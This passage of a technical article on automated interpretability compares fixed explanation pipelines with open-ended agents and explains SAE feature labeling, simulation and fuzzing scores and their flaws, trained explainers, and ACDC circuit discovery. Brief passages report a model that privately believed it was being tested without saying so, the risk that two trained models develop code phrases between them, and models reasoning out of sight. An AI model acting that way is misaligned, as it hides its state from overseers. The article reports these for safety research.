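# Fixed explanation pipelines and open-ended agents in automated interpretability

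## What separates a fixed pipeline from an open-ended agent?

Automated interpretability uses programs and language models to explain what the parts of a neural network do. It grew out of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out how a trained network's internal activity produces its behaviour. At first they did this by hand, one part at a time. The systems that now do some of this work differ mostly in how much they leave to a language model. Fixed pipelines put every part of the network through the same stages in the same order, while open-ended agents give a language model a set of tools and let it choose each experiment after seeing the result of the last one.

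The *subject model* is the network under study, and the *backbone* is the language model that drives the explaining system. The two can differ greatly in size. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a summary written for a class, describes a 2023 OpenAI system in which GPT-4 wrote the explanations for a much smaller subject model, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

### The parts that need explaining

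A neuron is a unit that outputs one number, its activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an ideal neuron that has a large activation at the word "blue" and almost none elsewhere. Raising or lowering its activation shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. Such a neuron is easy to explain, but many real neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. The usual account is that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for every concept.

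Researchers therefore often look for features instead. As most of these systems use the term, a feature is a direction in the model's activity, meaning a pattern across many neurons that tracks some concept. For example, adding a refusal direction to a language model's activity makes the model more likely to turn a request down, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to do so. The model may also represent refusal in other places.

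To find features in bulk, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the subject model's activity as a few active features out of many thousands. Suppose the activity at some layer is a list $h$ of 2,000 numbers. An encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of, say, 16,000 feature activations, and a decoder $D$ tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$. Training minimises the average of

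$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strong that push is. On the sentence "We tied the boat to the bank", perhaps fifty of the 16,000 features would be active at the last word, including one for rivers and one for boats. But training yields only unnamed directions, so someone or something still has to work out that a given direction means "rivers".

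The components of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, are larger than neurons. They are attention heads, which mainly move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour. The induction circuit, for example, consists of two kinds of attention head and lets a model that has read A B C A B continue with C. The previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C holds information about the first B. When the model reaches the second B, the induction head finds the position that holds information about an earlier B and makes the token there, C, more likely as the next token.

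How does anyone know that a head belongs to a circuit? The standard test is activation patching: researchers replace a component's activity with its activity on another input and measure how the output changes. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, use the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Change the second "John" to "Mary" and the right answer becomes "John". A researcher can run the original prompt but swap in one head's output from the altered prompt. If $M$ measures the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", the effect of patching a set of components $S$ on prompt $x$ is

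$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})),$$

where $f$ is the model and $\tilde{h}_S$ the borrowed activity. If the preference drops from 3 to 1, the head has an effect of 2. A head with an effect near zero probably has little to do with this task, although a backup head can hide the loss of an important one. Finding which components belong to a circuit, before anyone says what they do, is called localisation.

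A patient researcher can do all of this for one attention head or one feature, but there are too many to study this way. Sparse autoencoders have recovered millions of features from single models. At ten minutes each, a million features would take one person some 167,000 hours, or more than eighty working years, and the work would have to be repeated for the next model. Circuits have fewer parts, but each part takes longer because researchers have to look for patterns across many results, propose a role and write new prompts to test it. Haklay and colleagues call human expertise the bottleneck in this work.

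### Four decisions

Developers of ordinary language-model software draw a similar distinction. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates workflows, in which language models and tools are "orchestrated through predefined code paths", from agents, in which the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". LangChain, which makes widely used software for building such systems, draws the same distinction in its documentation. Microsoft, in its Agent Framework documentation, frames the choice as whether the model or the developer should decide what happens next.

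Investigating a neural network involves four decisions about what to do next: which inputs to try, which tool to use, what to do after a failed test, and when to stop. Systems fall into three designs, depending on who makes these decisions.

| Decision | Fixed pipeline | Fixed-stage loop | Open agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs to try | Designers, by a rule set in advance | Designers set the rule; a language model may write the inputs at a set stage | Backbone |
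| Which tool to use | Designers | Designers | Backbone, from a toolset that the designers supply |
| What to do after a failed test | Nothing: the system records the low score | Revise the explanation and test again, as the designers prescribed | Backbone: revise, test something else or start over |
| When to stop | After the last stage | At a target score or a round limit | Backbone, usually under a limit on rounds or cost |

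A fixed pipeline never returns to an earlier stage. In the OpenAI system, for example, a language model explains a neuron, another predicts the neuron's activations from the explanation, and a program scores the match. A fixed-stage loop does return to earlier stages, but along a route set by its designers. It is still a workflow in Anthropic's terms, since Anthropic classifies as a workflow the pattern in which one model call writes an answer and another criticises it repeatedly. MAIA is an open-ended vision agent that proposes its own test images and reads the results before choosing the next experiment.

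Some systems don't fit neatly into either column. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, a method in which a language model explains a unit and then writes new text to test the explanation. SASC is a fixed pipeline because the model writes the tests only once, at a point the designers chose, and a bad result doesn't change what happens next. Haklay and colleagues' agent must follow the same steps in every round: read the last results, list three to five hypotheses, and propose experiments. Within those steps, the backbone model picks the tools, writes the prompts and decides when it has enough evidence. It therefore counts as an open agent on the four decisions, though it has less freedom than the word "open" suggests.

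### One unit, three investigations

A hypothetical unit in a language model fires on the word "bank" only when the surrounding text is about rivers, regardless of what the word means in its sentence.

A fixed pipeline starts by running a large body of text through the subject model and keeping the exemplars, the inputs that activate the unit most. For example, a unit that responds to riverbanks might have twenty exemplars about fishing, floods and canal boats, all containing the word "bank". The *explainer*, the model that writes the explanation, might then produce "the word 'bank'". The exemplars can't contradict this, because they include no case where "bank" appeared and the unit didn't activate. Next, the *simulator*, a model that is given only the explanation, predicts the unit's activations on other texts. If one of them uses "bank" in a passage about mortgages, the prediction is wrong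 and the score drops. The system stores the explanation with its poor score and moves on to the next unit. If the scoring texts contain no financial banks, the explanation scores well and nobody notices the mistake.

A fixed-stage loop begins the same way. In the next stage, a language model writes ten sentences that should activate the unit if the explanation is right. "The bank approved the loan" doesn't activate it, but "We moored at the bank" does so strongly. The explainer receives both results and revises its explanation to "'bank' in the sense of a river's edge". The next ten sentences are written to fit this explanation and all activate the unit, so the loop reaches its target score and stops. The new explanation is better but still wrong. Every sentence about a river's edge was also about a river, so the test could not show whether the unit was responding to the meaning of the word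 or the topic of the text.

An open-ended agent that reached the same explanation as the pipeline could go on to test whether the unit responds to the topic of rivers or to "bank" in the sense of sloping ground. It might write a sentence about rivers that uses the financial sense, such as "After the river flooded the ferry yard, the bank called in the owner's loan." If the unit fires on that sentence but not on one about a grassy bank beside a railway, the agent would conclude that the topic matters and the sense of the word does not. It might then suppress the unit and check whether the model's next words drift away from rivers, since a unit can track a concept without affecting the model's output.

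Nothing in the design guarantees that the backbone will write the sentence about the flooded ferry yard. It could instead write five more sentences about mooring boats and stop with the same answer that the loop gave. A designer who had foreseen the problem could also have added a stage to the loop that always writes sentences with topic and meaning crossed. The open agent can invent a test that no designer planned for, but experiments are needed to show how often a backbone does this.

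### Fixed order, variable result

A fixed pipeline can give different answers on different runs. Google's *Sequential agents*, a page of documentation for developers, describes a program that runs its steps in a strict order, and calls it deterministic for that reason. In the page's example, the program writes some code, reviews it and then improves it. Each step is a call to a language model, so its output can vary between runs even though the order of the steps stays the same.

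Part of the variation is deliberate, because language models normally pick each token at random from a set of likely ones. Developers can switch that off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, but the output still varies. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He sampled 1,000 answers to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from one large open model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

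The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, with ordinary floating-point numbers, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the sums. Occasionally the tiny difference changes which of two nearly equal tokens is chosen, and that changes the text that follows. He rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test on a smaller model.

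Engineers can make either kind of system repeatable. An open-ended agent that ran on He's modified software, with tools that always return the same output, would repeat its whole investigation step for step. Without those conditions, a token that differs between runs may change the wording of a pipeline's explanation, but in an agent it can change which experiment comes next and therefore all the evidence the backbone receives afterward.

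### Systems that only carry the name

The word "agent" doesn't reliably indicate which design a system has. Google's documentation calls its strictly ordered program a `SequentialAgent`. The `LoopAgent` in Google's *Loop template workflow agent* is a fixed-stage loop that repeats its steps for a set number of rounds or until it meets a stopping condition, with no AI model controlling the repetition. Microsoft's software lets developers wrap a workflow so that it looks like an agent to any program that calls it.

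Interpretability papers also use the word "agent" for parts of a fixed pipeline. Barez and colleagues describe what they call a classical pipeline, in which an "Investigator Agent" reads strongly activating texts and writes a hypothesis, and a "Simulator Agent" predicts activations from it. Neither agent chooses an experiment. In their version, a low score also sends the feature back for another look, so the system is a fixed-stage loop. Many systems with "agent" in the title are also fixed, judging by who makes the four decisions.

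### The steps of an investigation

Whatever the design, the work divides into roughly the same steps:

1. Choose the behaviour to explain, such as completing the sentence about Mary and John.
2. Localise it: find the components or features involved.
3. Gather exemplars.
4. Form a hypothesis about what a part does.
5. Design a test that could prove the hypothesis wrong.
6. Run the test on the subject model.
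7. Score the hypothesis against the result.
8. Stop, or go back to an earlier step.

Few systems cover all eight steps. One that labels the features of a sparse autoencoder is given those features, so it starts at the exemplars. Haklay and colleagues start with a circuit that other researchers have localised and ask only what its components do. The choice of inputs arises at steps 3 and 5, and the choice of tool mostly at step 5. The remaining two decisions both come at step 8. At that step, a fixed pipeline always stops, a fixed-stage loop returns to the step its designers specified, and an open agent can return to any step its tools allow.

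## How does an explain-simulate-score pipeline work, and what does its score miss?

Most pipelines that label neurons and features derive from the one that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL. Because 300,000 explanations are too many for people to read, researchers sort them by score, drop the low ones and compare methods by their average score. This filters out wrong explanations that score low but keeps those that score high, and several groups have tried to find out how common the high-scoring errors are.

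### From activations to a score

The pipeline records the neuron's activation at every token of a large body of text, picks the exemplars, and rescales the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. The explainer receives each exemplar as a column of tokens, each with its number beside it, and writes a short phrase such as "places in France".

The simulator gets only the phrase and an excerpt, and for each token it has to answer with a number from 0 to 10. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the pipeline uses all of these probabilities. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), who restate the procedure in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, describe the simulated activation as an expected value:

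$$\hat a_t = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k \, p_t(k),$$

where $p_t(k)$ is the probability of the answer $k$ at token $t$. If the simulator gives "Paris" a 60% chance of being an 8, a 30% chance of being a 9 and a 10% chance of being a 5, the simulated activation is 4.8 + 2.7 + 0.5 = 8.

The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the simulated ones, pooled over all the tokens in the scoring excerpts:

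$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}} .$$

Suppose the text is "We visited Paris and Rome", the true activations are (0, 0, 10, 0, 5) and the simulated ones are (0, 1, 8, 0, 2). The averages are 3 and 2.2. Subtracting each average from its own list, multiplying the results pair by pair and adding them up gives 57. The squared deviations add up to 80 and 44.8, so $r = 57/\sqrt{80 \times 44.8} \approx 0.95$. This score is very high even though the explanation mentions only France and the neuron also responds to Rome. If the simulator had predicted 0 for "Rome", missing one of the neuron's two activations, $r$ would still be 0.85, because the large activation on "Paris" dominates the sum. Doubling all the predictions would not change $r$, because correlation ignores scale.

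OpenAI reported that it had explained all 307,200 neurons in the subject model and that more than 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and Choi and colleagues give the average as 0.151. Human-written explanations did better than GPT-4's. Scores rose when GPT-4 also proposed counterexamples and revised its explanations, which turned the pipeline into a loop with fixed stages.

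These results are from 2023, and explainers have improved since. But one limit that OpenAI stated at the time doesn't depend on the explainer's quality. The explanation covers only which text activates the neuron, not what the neuron does in the model. A neuron that activates on full stops might help the model start the next sentence with a capital letter or help it count sentences, and the explanation "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

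### Broad explanations and missing counterexamples

Leo Gao of the OpenAI team discovered a neuron for "don't stop" and first noticed that GPT-4's explanations were too broad. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, later used a similar feature to show how the scoring method allows such explanations. The feature activates on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" is too broad, and one that mentions only "stop" after "don't" is too narrow.

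Suppose the pipeline scores both explanations on ten excerpts of 64 tokens each. Five are top exemplars, of which three contain "don't stop" and two contain "won't stop", and the feature's activation is 10 on each "stop". The other five are random text in which the word doesn't occur. The simulator predicts 10 on each "stop" and 0 everywhere else from the broad explanation, which is exactly right, so $r = 1$. It predicts only three of the five activations from the narrow one, and $r$ drops to 0.77. The test penalises the narrow explanation for missing some of the feature's activity, but it can't penalise the broad one for the false alarms it would produce on other text, because the feature is active on every "stop" in these excerpts.

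If five excerpts about bus stops and full stops, with one "stop" in each, replace the random text, the broad explanation leads the simulator to predict ten activations. Half of them are false, and $r$ falls to 0.70. That score is still far above OpenAI's average, even though the test now includes the right counterexamples.

Pipelines do include random text in order to catch broad explanations, but it seldom contains the cases that would catch them. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) work out the odds for a neuron that activates on "2000" and has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's scoring set had five top excerpts and five random ones. If a share $q$ of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one random excerpt exposes the mistake is

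$$1 - (1 - q)^5 \approx 5q .$$

If "2001" appears in one excerpt out of a thousand, a random sample of five excerpts will not include it 99.5% of the time, and a sample of fifty will still not include it about 95% of the time. To catch the mistake, a designer has to look for "2001" on purpose, and they would only know to do that after reading the explanation.

### High scores on stricter tests

To measure how much this matters in practice, Huang and colleagues deliberately chose text to test the explanations. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored 0.8 or more, the top 0.6% of OpenAI's release. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that each explanation covers and wrote a sentence containing each one. To find activating text that the explanations miss, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings that activate each neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the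 explanation covers them.

The neurons activated on 64% of the strings that their explanations covered (the precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the strings that activated the neurons (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. A neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

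Part of the gap comes from a difference in definition. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had based its explanations on the strongest activations. But this difference can't account for "Thursday", where the explanation predicts an activation and there is none. Among the 300 explanations, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it didn't help identify the better ones. However, all 300 had scored between 0.8 and 1, and the score could still separate good explanations from terrible ones over a wider range.

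Huang and colleagues also ran a causal test. If a neuron carries the year in a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", copying in its activation from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They ran such swaps on tasks about numbers, verb tense and capital cities. They ranked the neurons in a layer by how well GPT-4's explanations tied them to the concept, swapped the top few percent, and counted how often the output changed as it should. On most tasks this worked about as well as swapping randomly chosen neurons, and only the explanations about numbers did better.

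The explanations were a poor guide to which neurons mattered for these tasks. Huang and colleagues also ranked the same neurons by how strongly each one activates on words for the concept compared with other words, and the neurons at the top of that ranking had much larger effects than those chosen by their explanations. The nature of neurons may partly explain the weak results, since a transformer usually spreads a concept over hundreds of them and the researchers found no task where a single neuron made the difference.

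### Asking for a yes or a no

Each feature of a sparse autoencoder is inactive on almost all text, so an explanation is most useful for separating the text that activates the feature from the text that doesn't. Predicting the exact strength of the activation adds little. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), who include the developers of EleutherAI's pipeline, therefore treat the explanation as a yes-or-no classifier. They propose four ways to test the classifier, plus a fifth test based on the feature's effect on the output. All four classifier tests need far less computation than simulation, so a pipeline can use more test passages per feature.

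They also compared the scores with human ratings of how well 81 explanations fitted 700 passages in total. The rating scale ran from "not related" to a full description of the activating tokens. The last column gives the Spearman correlation between the scores and the human ratings, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Scorer | What the scoring model does | Correlation with human ratings |
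|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts an activation for every token | 0.60 |
| Detection | Decides which whole passages activate the feature | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marks in a passage are on the right tokens | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | Predicts the passage's text after reading the explanation | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Turns explanation and passages into vectors and compares them | 0.32 |
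| Intervention | Reads text that the subject model wrote with the feature turned up | Not rated |

In detection, the scorer might receive the explanation "'stop' after a negative" and five passages, and has to pick out the ones that activate the feature. It doesn't have to locate the activation within the passage. Fuzzing tests this by marking certain tokens. For this feature, "Please don't <<stop>> now" is marked correctly and "Please don't stop <<now>>" is marked incorrectly. An explanation that names the right word but leaves out the context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, particularly if the word is common, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

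Surprisal scoring rests on the fact that a language model can put a probability on any passage. If the explanation $z$ is good, reading it first should make an activating passage $x$ less surprising. The gain is

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z),$$

where $\tilde z$ is a fixed dummy explanation. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen activating passage shows a larger gain than a randomly chosen silent one. Embedding scoring makes the same comparison with a different quantity. A small model turns the explanation and each passage into vectors, as a search engine does with a query and its documents, and activating passages should lie closer to the explanation. It is the cheapest of the tests. Its weak agreement with human ratings makes it suitable mainly for a first sorting, and surprisal scoring fares no better.

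Intervention scoring is for features that have no sensible description in terms of input. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature in Pythia, a small model, that activates on a jumble of prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The explainer found no interesting pattern in those tokens alone. The pipeline then listed the words that the feature makes more likely as the next token. These were "her", "she", "herself" and other forms of the same pronoun, so the feature promotes female pronouns wherever one might come next.

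To score an explanation of this kind, the subject model continues a prompt $x$ twice, once normally (giving text $g$) and once with the feature turned up (giving text $i$). A scorer then judges how plausible the explanation is in light of each text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\mathbb{E}_i \log p(z \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_g \log p(z \mid g)\,\big].$$

The intervention score is high if the explanation fits the altered text much better than the normal text. A strong enough intervention could make the model repeat one word forever, which would be very easy to explain, so Paulo and colleagues compare scores only between interventions that shift the model's output by the same amount. In their tests on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Some features that score poorly in an ordinary pipeline are therefore quite easy to describe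 by their effect on the model's output.

These methods don't fully solve the bus stop problem. Detection includes passages that don't activate the feature, but the pipeline picks them at random, and EleutherAI concedes that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. It also found that its scorers were very bad at recognising wrongly marked passages in fuzzing. In a more direct test, a language model took 300 explanations and wrote ten sentences for each that should activate the feature. For a considerable share of the explanations, the sentences didn't activate it. Some of these failures may be due to the model that wrote the sentences. But a model given only the word "stop" as an explanation will often write about buses, and the feature then doesn't activate because the explanation left out the context it depends on.

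The choice of exemplars can make explanations too narrow or too vague. When the explainer in Paulo and colleagues' experiments saw only the top exemplars, it wrote short, specific phrases that failed on weaker activations. When it saw exemplars from the whole range of activation strengths, its explanations covered more of the feature's behaviour but were sometimes too vague to be useful. Many pipelines use top exemplars for both explaining and scoring, so their scores don't reflect the narrowness. Paulo and colleagues detected it because they scored each explanation on ten passages from each tenth of the activation range, along with 100 passages that didn't activate the feature.

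Explanations from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly higher than those from Llama 3.1 70B, and both scored close to a human's. Asking the explainer to reason step by step before answering didn't help significantly either. The evidence the pipeline supplied may have limited the scores more than the explainer did, since reasoning about examples of "don't stop" can't reveal how the feature responds to "bus stop".

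### Explainers trained for the task

Once there is a score, developers can train towards it. Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, did this for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their explainer writes 25 descriptions of each neuron from varying selections of exemplars, a simulator scores them all, and the pipeline keeps the best (best-of-$k$ sampling, with $k = 25$). For one neuron in the last layer, whose exemplars included English legal text, Russian and Italian, five of the candidates scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The losing descriptions were about technical terms, official documents or capital letters. The winning one listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", and the neuron does seem to respond to those letters regardless of language.

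The researchers also fine-tuned the simulator, a model with 8 billion parameters, to output activations directly, because prompting a large model to simulate 25 descriptions per neuron took too much compute. Then they fine-tuned the explainer on descriptions that had each scored highest out of 50 candidates. With 50 samples, the trained explainer reached a score that the untrained one would need about 150 samples to match.

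On 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert, one of the researchers, could check drafts against the simulator but wrote only about three per neuron, while the explainer had 25 attempts. The fine-tuned simulator may also have favoured the automated descriptions, because it was trained on descriptions written by a similar explainer. When Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the simulator, the averages dropped to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's.

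Best-of-$k$ is still a fixed pipeline, because it generates every candidate from the same kind of evidence and a low score doesn't lead to a new experiment. It also can't correct a fault in the score. If "the word 'stop'" and the accurate explanation both get 1.0, the pipeline has no basis for choosing the accurate one. If the test excerpts happen to give the broad phrase a higher score, more sampling makes that phrase more likely to be selected. Transluce's scoring set had 20 top excerpts and only five random ones. Users of the resulting database found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and Choi and colleagues list a score that rewards precision among the things they still need.

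Explainers and simulators can also share a mistake. Huang and colleagues give the example of the explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which might or might not include question marks. If both models read it as "only periods", the simulator can predict correctly and score well even though the explanation misleads a human reader. Training the two models on each other's output makes this more likely. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator can learn links between wording and activations that mean nothing to people. A high score then shows that the two models interpret the wording in the same way, which may not be how a person would interpret it.

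A newer kind of explainer doesn't use exemplars. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) feed a feature's direction into a language model in place of a word and train the model to describe the feature. They trained it on existing labels for features of Llama-3.1-8B. On 1,550 features held out of training, the explainer's descriptions got a simulation score of 45.1 out of 100, compared with 43.3 for the existing labels. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored only 33.7, so the explainer had learned to do more than reuse labels from similar features.

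A model trained to imitate labels can beat them, probably because training on tens of thousands of labels averages out their individual errors. Errors that run through the whole set don't average out, so a tendency to write broad labels would carry over to the new explainer. Li and colleagues also found that the subject model was the best starting point for its own explainer. A version of Llama almost nine times larger did no better on the features, and clearly worse on raw activity that didn't come from a sparse autoencoder, scoring 33.8 against the subject model's 49.7.

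*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that drops the labels as well. It uses two copies of the subject model. The verbaliser turns the model's activity at one point in a text into a written description, and the reconstructor estimates the activity from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstructed activity match the original. The explanation therefore covers everything the model represents at one moment, rather than one feature across many texts, and the score measures how much of the activity can be recovered from the description.

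This training doesn't reward the text for being true or even readable, so in principle the pair could settle on phrases that work as a code between them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions did become more informative during training, and they checked their main findings with other methods. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

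Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from the long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms towards research that could help with safety work within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its output and written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey therefore considers methods that directly inspect a model's internal activity more urgent.

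### Scoring the items without the explanation

All scoring methods that use test passages assume that a model needs the explanation to judge the passages correctly. Chen (2026) showed in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that this is false for much of the public data. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and their labels, stores the fuzzing items from its own pipeline. For 500 random features of GPT-2 small, the pipeline had cropped the activating passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which put the peak on the ninth token 91.3% of the time. The incorrect items had marks at other, largely arbitrary positions.

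Chen therefore tried a rule that accepts an item whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the explanation or the words. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect items, was 0.979, where guessing would give 0.5. The language models that had scored these items, and were given the explanations, reached 0.838. A rule based only on the number of marks reached 0.969, because incorrect items had 3.6 marks on average and correct ones had 1.9.

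Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and inferred which version had run. If the marks on incorrect items were instead at random positions, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880. It would still beat the language models on average, but in only about half the runs. The score of the rule that counts marks doesn't depend on which version ran.

EleutherAI's current software no longer crops passages this way by default, but it always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in an incorrect item, which also gives the answer away. A rule that rejects any item with a mark there scores 0.978. The software also reuses a random seed, so the explainer has already read ten of the 50 test passages for each feature.

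OpenAI's original data has a related weakness. The release lists each neuron's five top excerpts first, and predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons. GPT-4's simulator got 0.160. It didn't know the order of the excerpts and so can't have exploited it, but the comparison shows how far one can get by knowing which excerpts are active, with no idea which words are responsible. Chen separates the two kinds of knowledge by splitting the score:

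$$r = \rho_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat v)} + \rho_{\text{between}}\sqrt{v\,\hat v} .$$

Here $\rho_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average, and $\rho_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the excerpts' averages. The terms $v$ and $\hat v$ are the shares of the variance in the true and simulated activations that lie between excerpts. This split can show where an improvement comes from. When Chen ran Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities over a fixed list of answers, on OpenAI's neurons, it scored 0.037 higher than GPT-4's simulator. Of that gain, 0.027 came from telling active excerpts from inactive ones and only 0.010 from finding the right tokens.

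Very few of Neuronpedia's items can show whether the language models that scored them used the shortcuts. Each scorer had only 16 items on which the position of the mark pointed to the wrong answer, and the scorers mostly answered those correctly. Their accuracy did rise with that of the rule that counts marks, but this could simply mean that some features are easier by any method. Chen also cut new passages from ordinary web text at random offsets, so that position gave no clue to the answer. On these passages, Jev and an open 8-billion-parameter Llama model clearly used the explanations. Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled between features, and the Llama model scored 0.194 and 0.019.

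The harm to rankings is also unproven. Jev's scores fell for 44 of 49 features when it moved from Neuronpedia's passages to the new ones, but the order of the features stayed similar (Spearman correlation 0.73). These results suggest that a score of 0.84 from a public pipeline is, by itself, weak evidence of how good an explanation is, but a feature with a score of 0.9 may still have a better explanation than one with 0.6.

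Researchers often use the average score to compare whole sparse autoencoders. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supports a new training method partly by reporting an average gain of 3.8 percentage points in such a score. Chen didn't test such comparisons, but cites two studies from 2026 that give reason for caution. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the pipeline's settings, such as the choice of corpus, can affect scores more than the autoencoder's design does. Heap and colleagues found that the usual metrics give good scores even when an autoencoder is trained on a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing.

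The pipeline remains the usual way to label features in bulk, and Chen's proposed repairs would keep it fixed. Designers can cut passages at random offsets, mark incorrect items in the same pattern as correct ones, and publish the model's score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the explanation. Chen built the passages with random offsets but worked out the matching marks only on paper. Neither change would add a passage about a bus stop to the test for a feature that responds to "don't stop". Such a passage has to be chosen with that particular explanation in mind, and no designer can list these passages in advance for a million features.

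## Which parts of circuit discovery run as an algorithm?

A program can run the whole localisation search without a language model. The search produces a list of components and connections, and activation patching works in the same way for each of them, whereas a good test of a feature's label has to suit the label's wording. People still make several choices before the search starts, and those choices affect which circuit it finds.

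*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual work of finding a circuit into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, represent the model as a graph of connected parts, and then patch those parts repeatedly until only the necessary ones remain. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the third step.

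### Choices before the search

One test case is the Greater-Than task. GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model, is given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and completes the year with 18 or a higher number. The researcher writes many prompts like this and pairs each with a counterfactual prompt, a similar text that does not call for the behaviour. In this task, the counterfactual has a start year ending in 01, which rules out almost no end years.

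The choice of counterfactual determines which components the search can detect. In the sentence about Mary and John, changing only the second "John" to "Mary" leaves the opening words unchanged. A head that reads only those words produces the same output on both prompts, so patching it has no effect and it looks irrelevant. Conmy and colleagues instead used counterfactuals with three unrelated names, which also change that head's output. They found the same problem in small transformers whose circuits they already knew. ACDC missed components that depended only on a token's position until the researchers also scrambled the positions in the counterfactuals.

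The researcher also chooses the metric. A task metric for Greater-Than is the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid years. A more general choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for every next token before and after a change. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

Researchers also choose how detailed the graph is. If its nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 connections, because each component can take input from every earlier one. A finer graph has a separate node for each token position, which makes the search slower. Conmy and colleagues left positions out when they studied a small model that completes Python documentation, so their graph could show only a single node for a head that does different jobs at two positions.

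The last choice is a threshold, $\tau$, for how much damage a removal may do. A low threshold keeps more connections.

### One connection at a time

With these choices in place, ACDC runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompts and store the signal on every connection.
2. Start from the full graph and go to the component nearest the output.
3. Take one connection into that component, replace its signal with the stored one, and run the model on the original prompts.
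4. If the metric worsens by less than $\tau$, remove the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.
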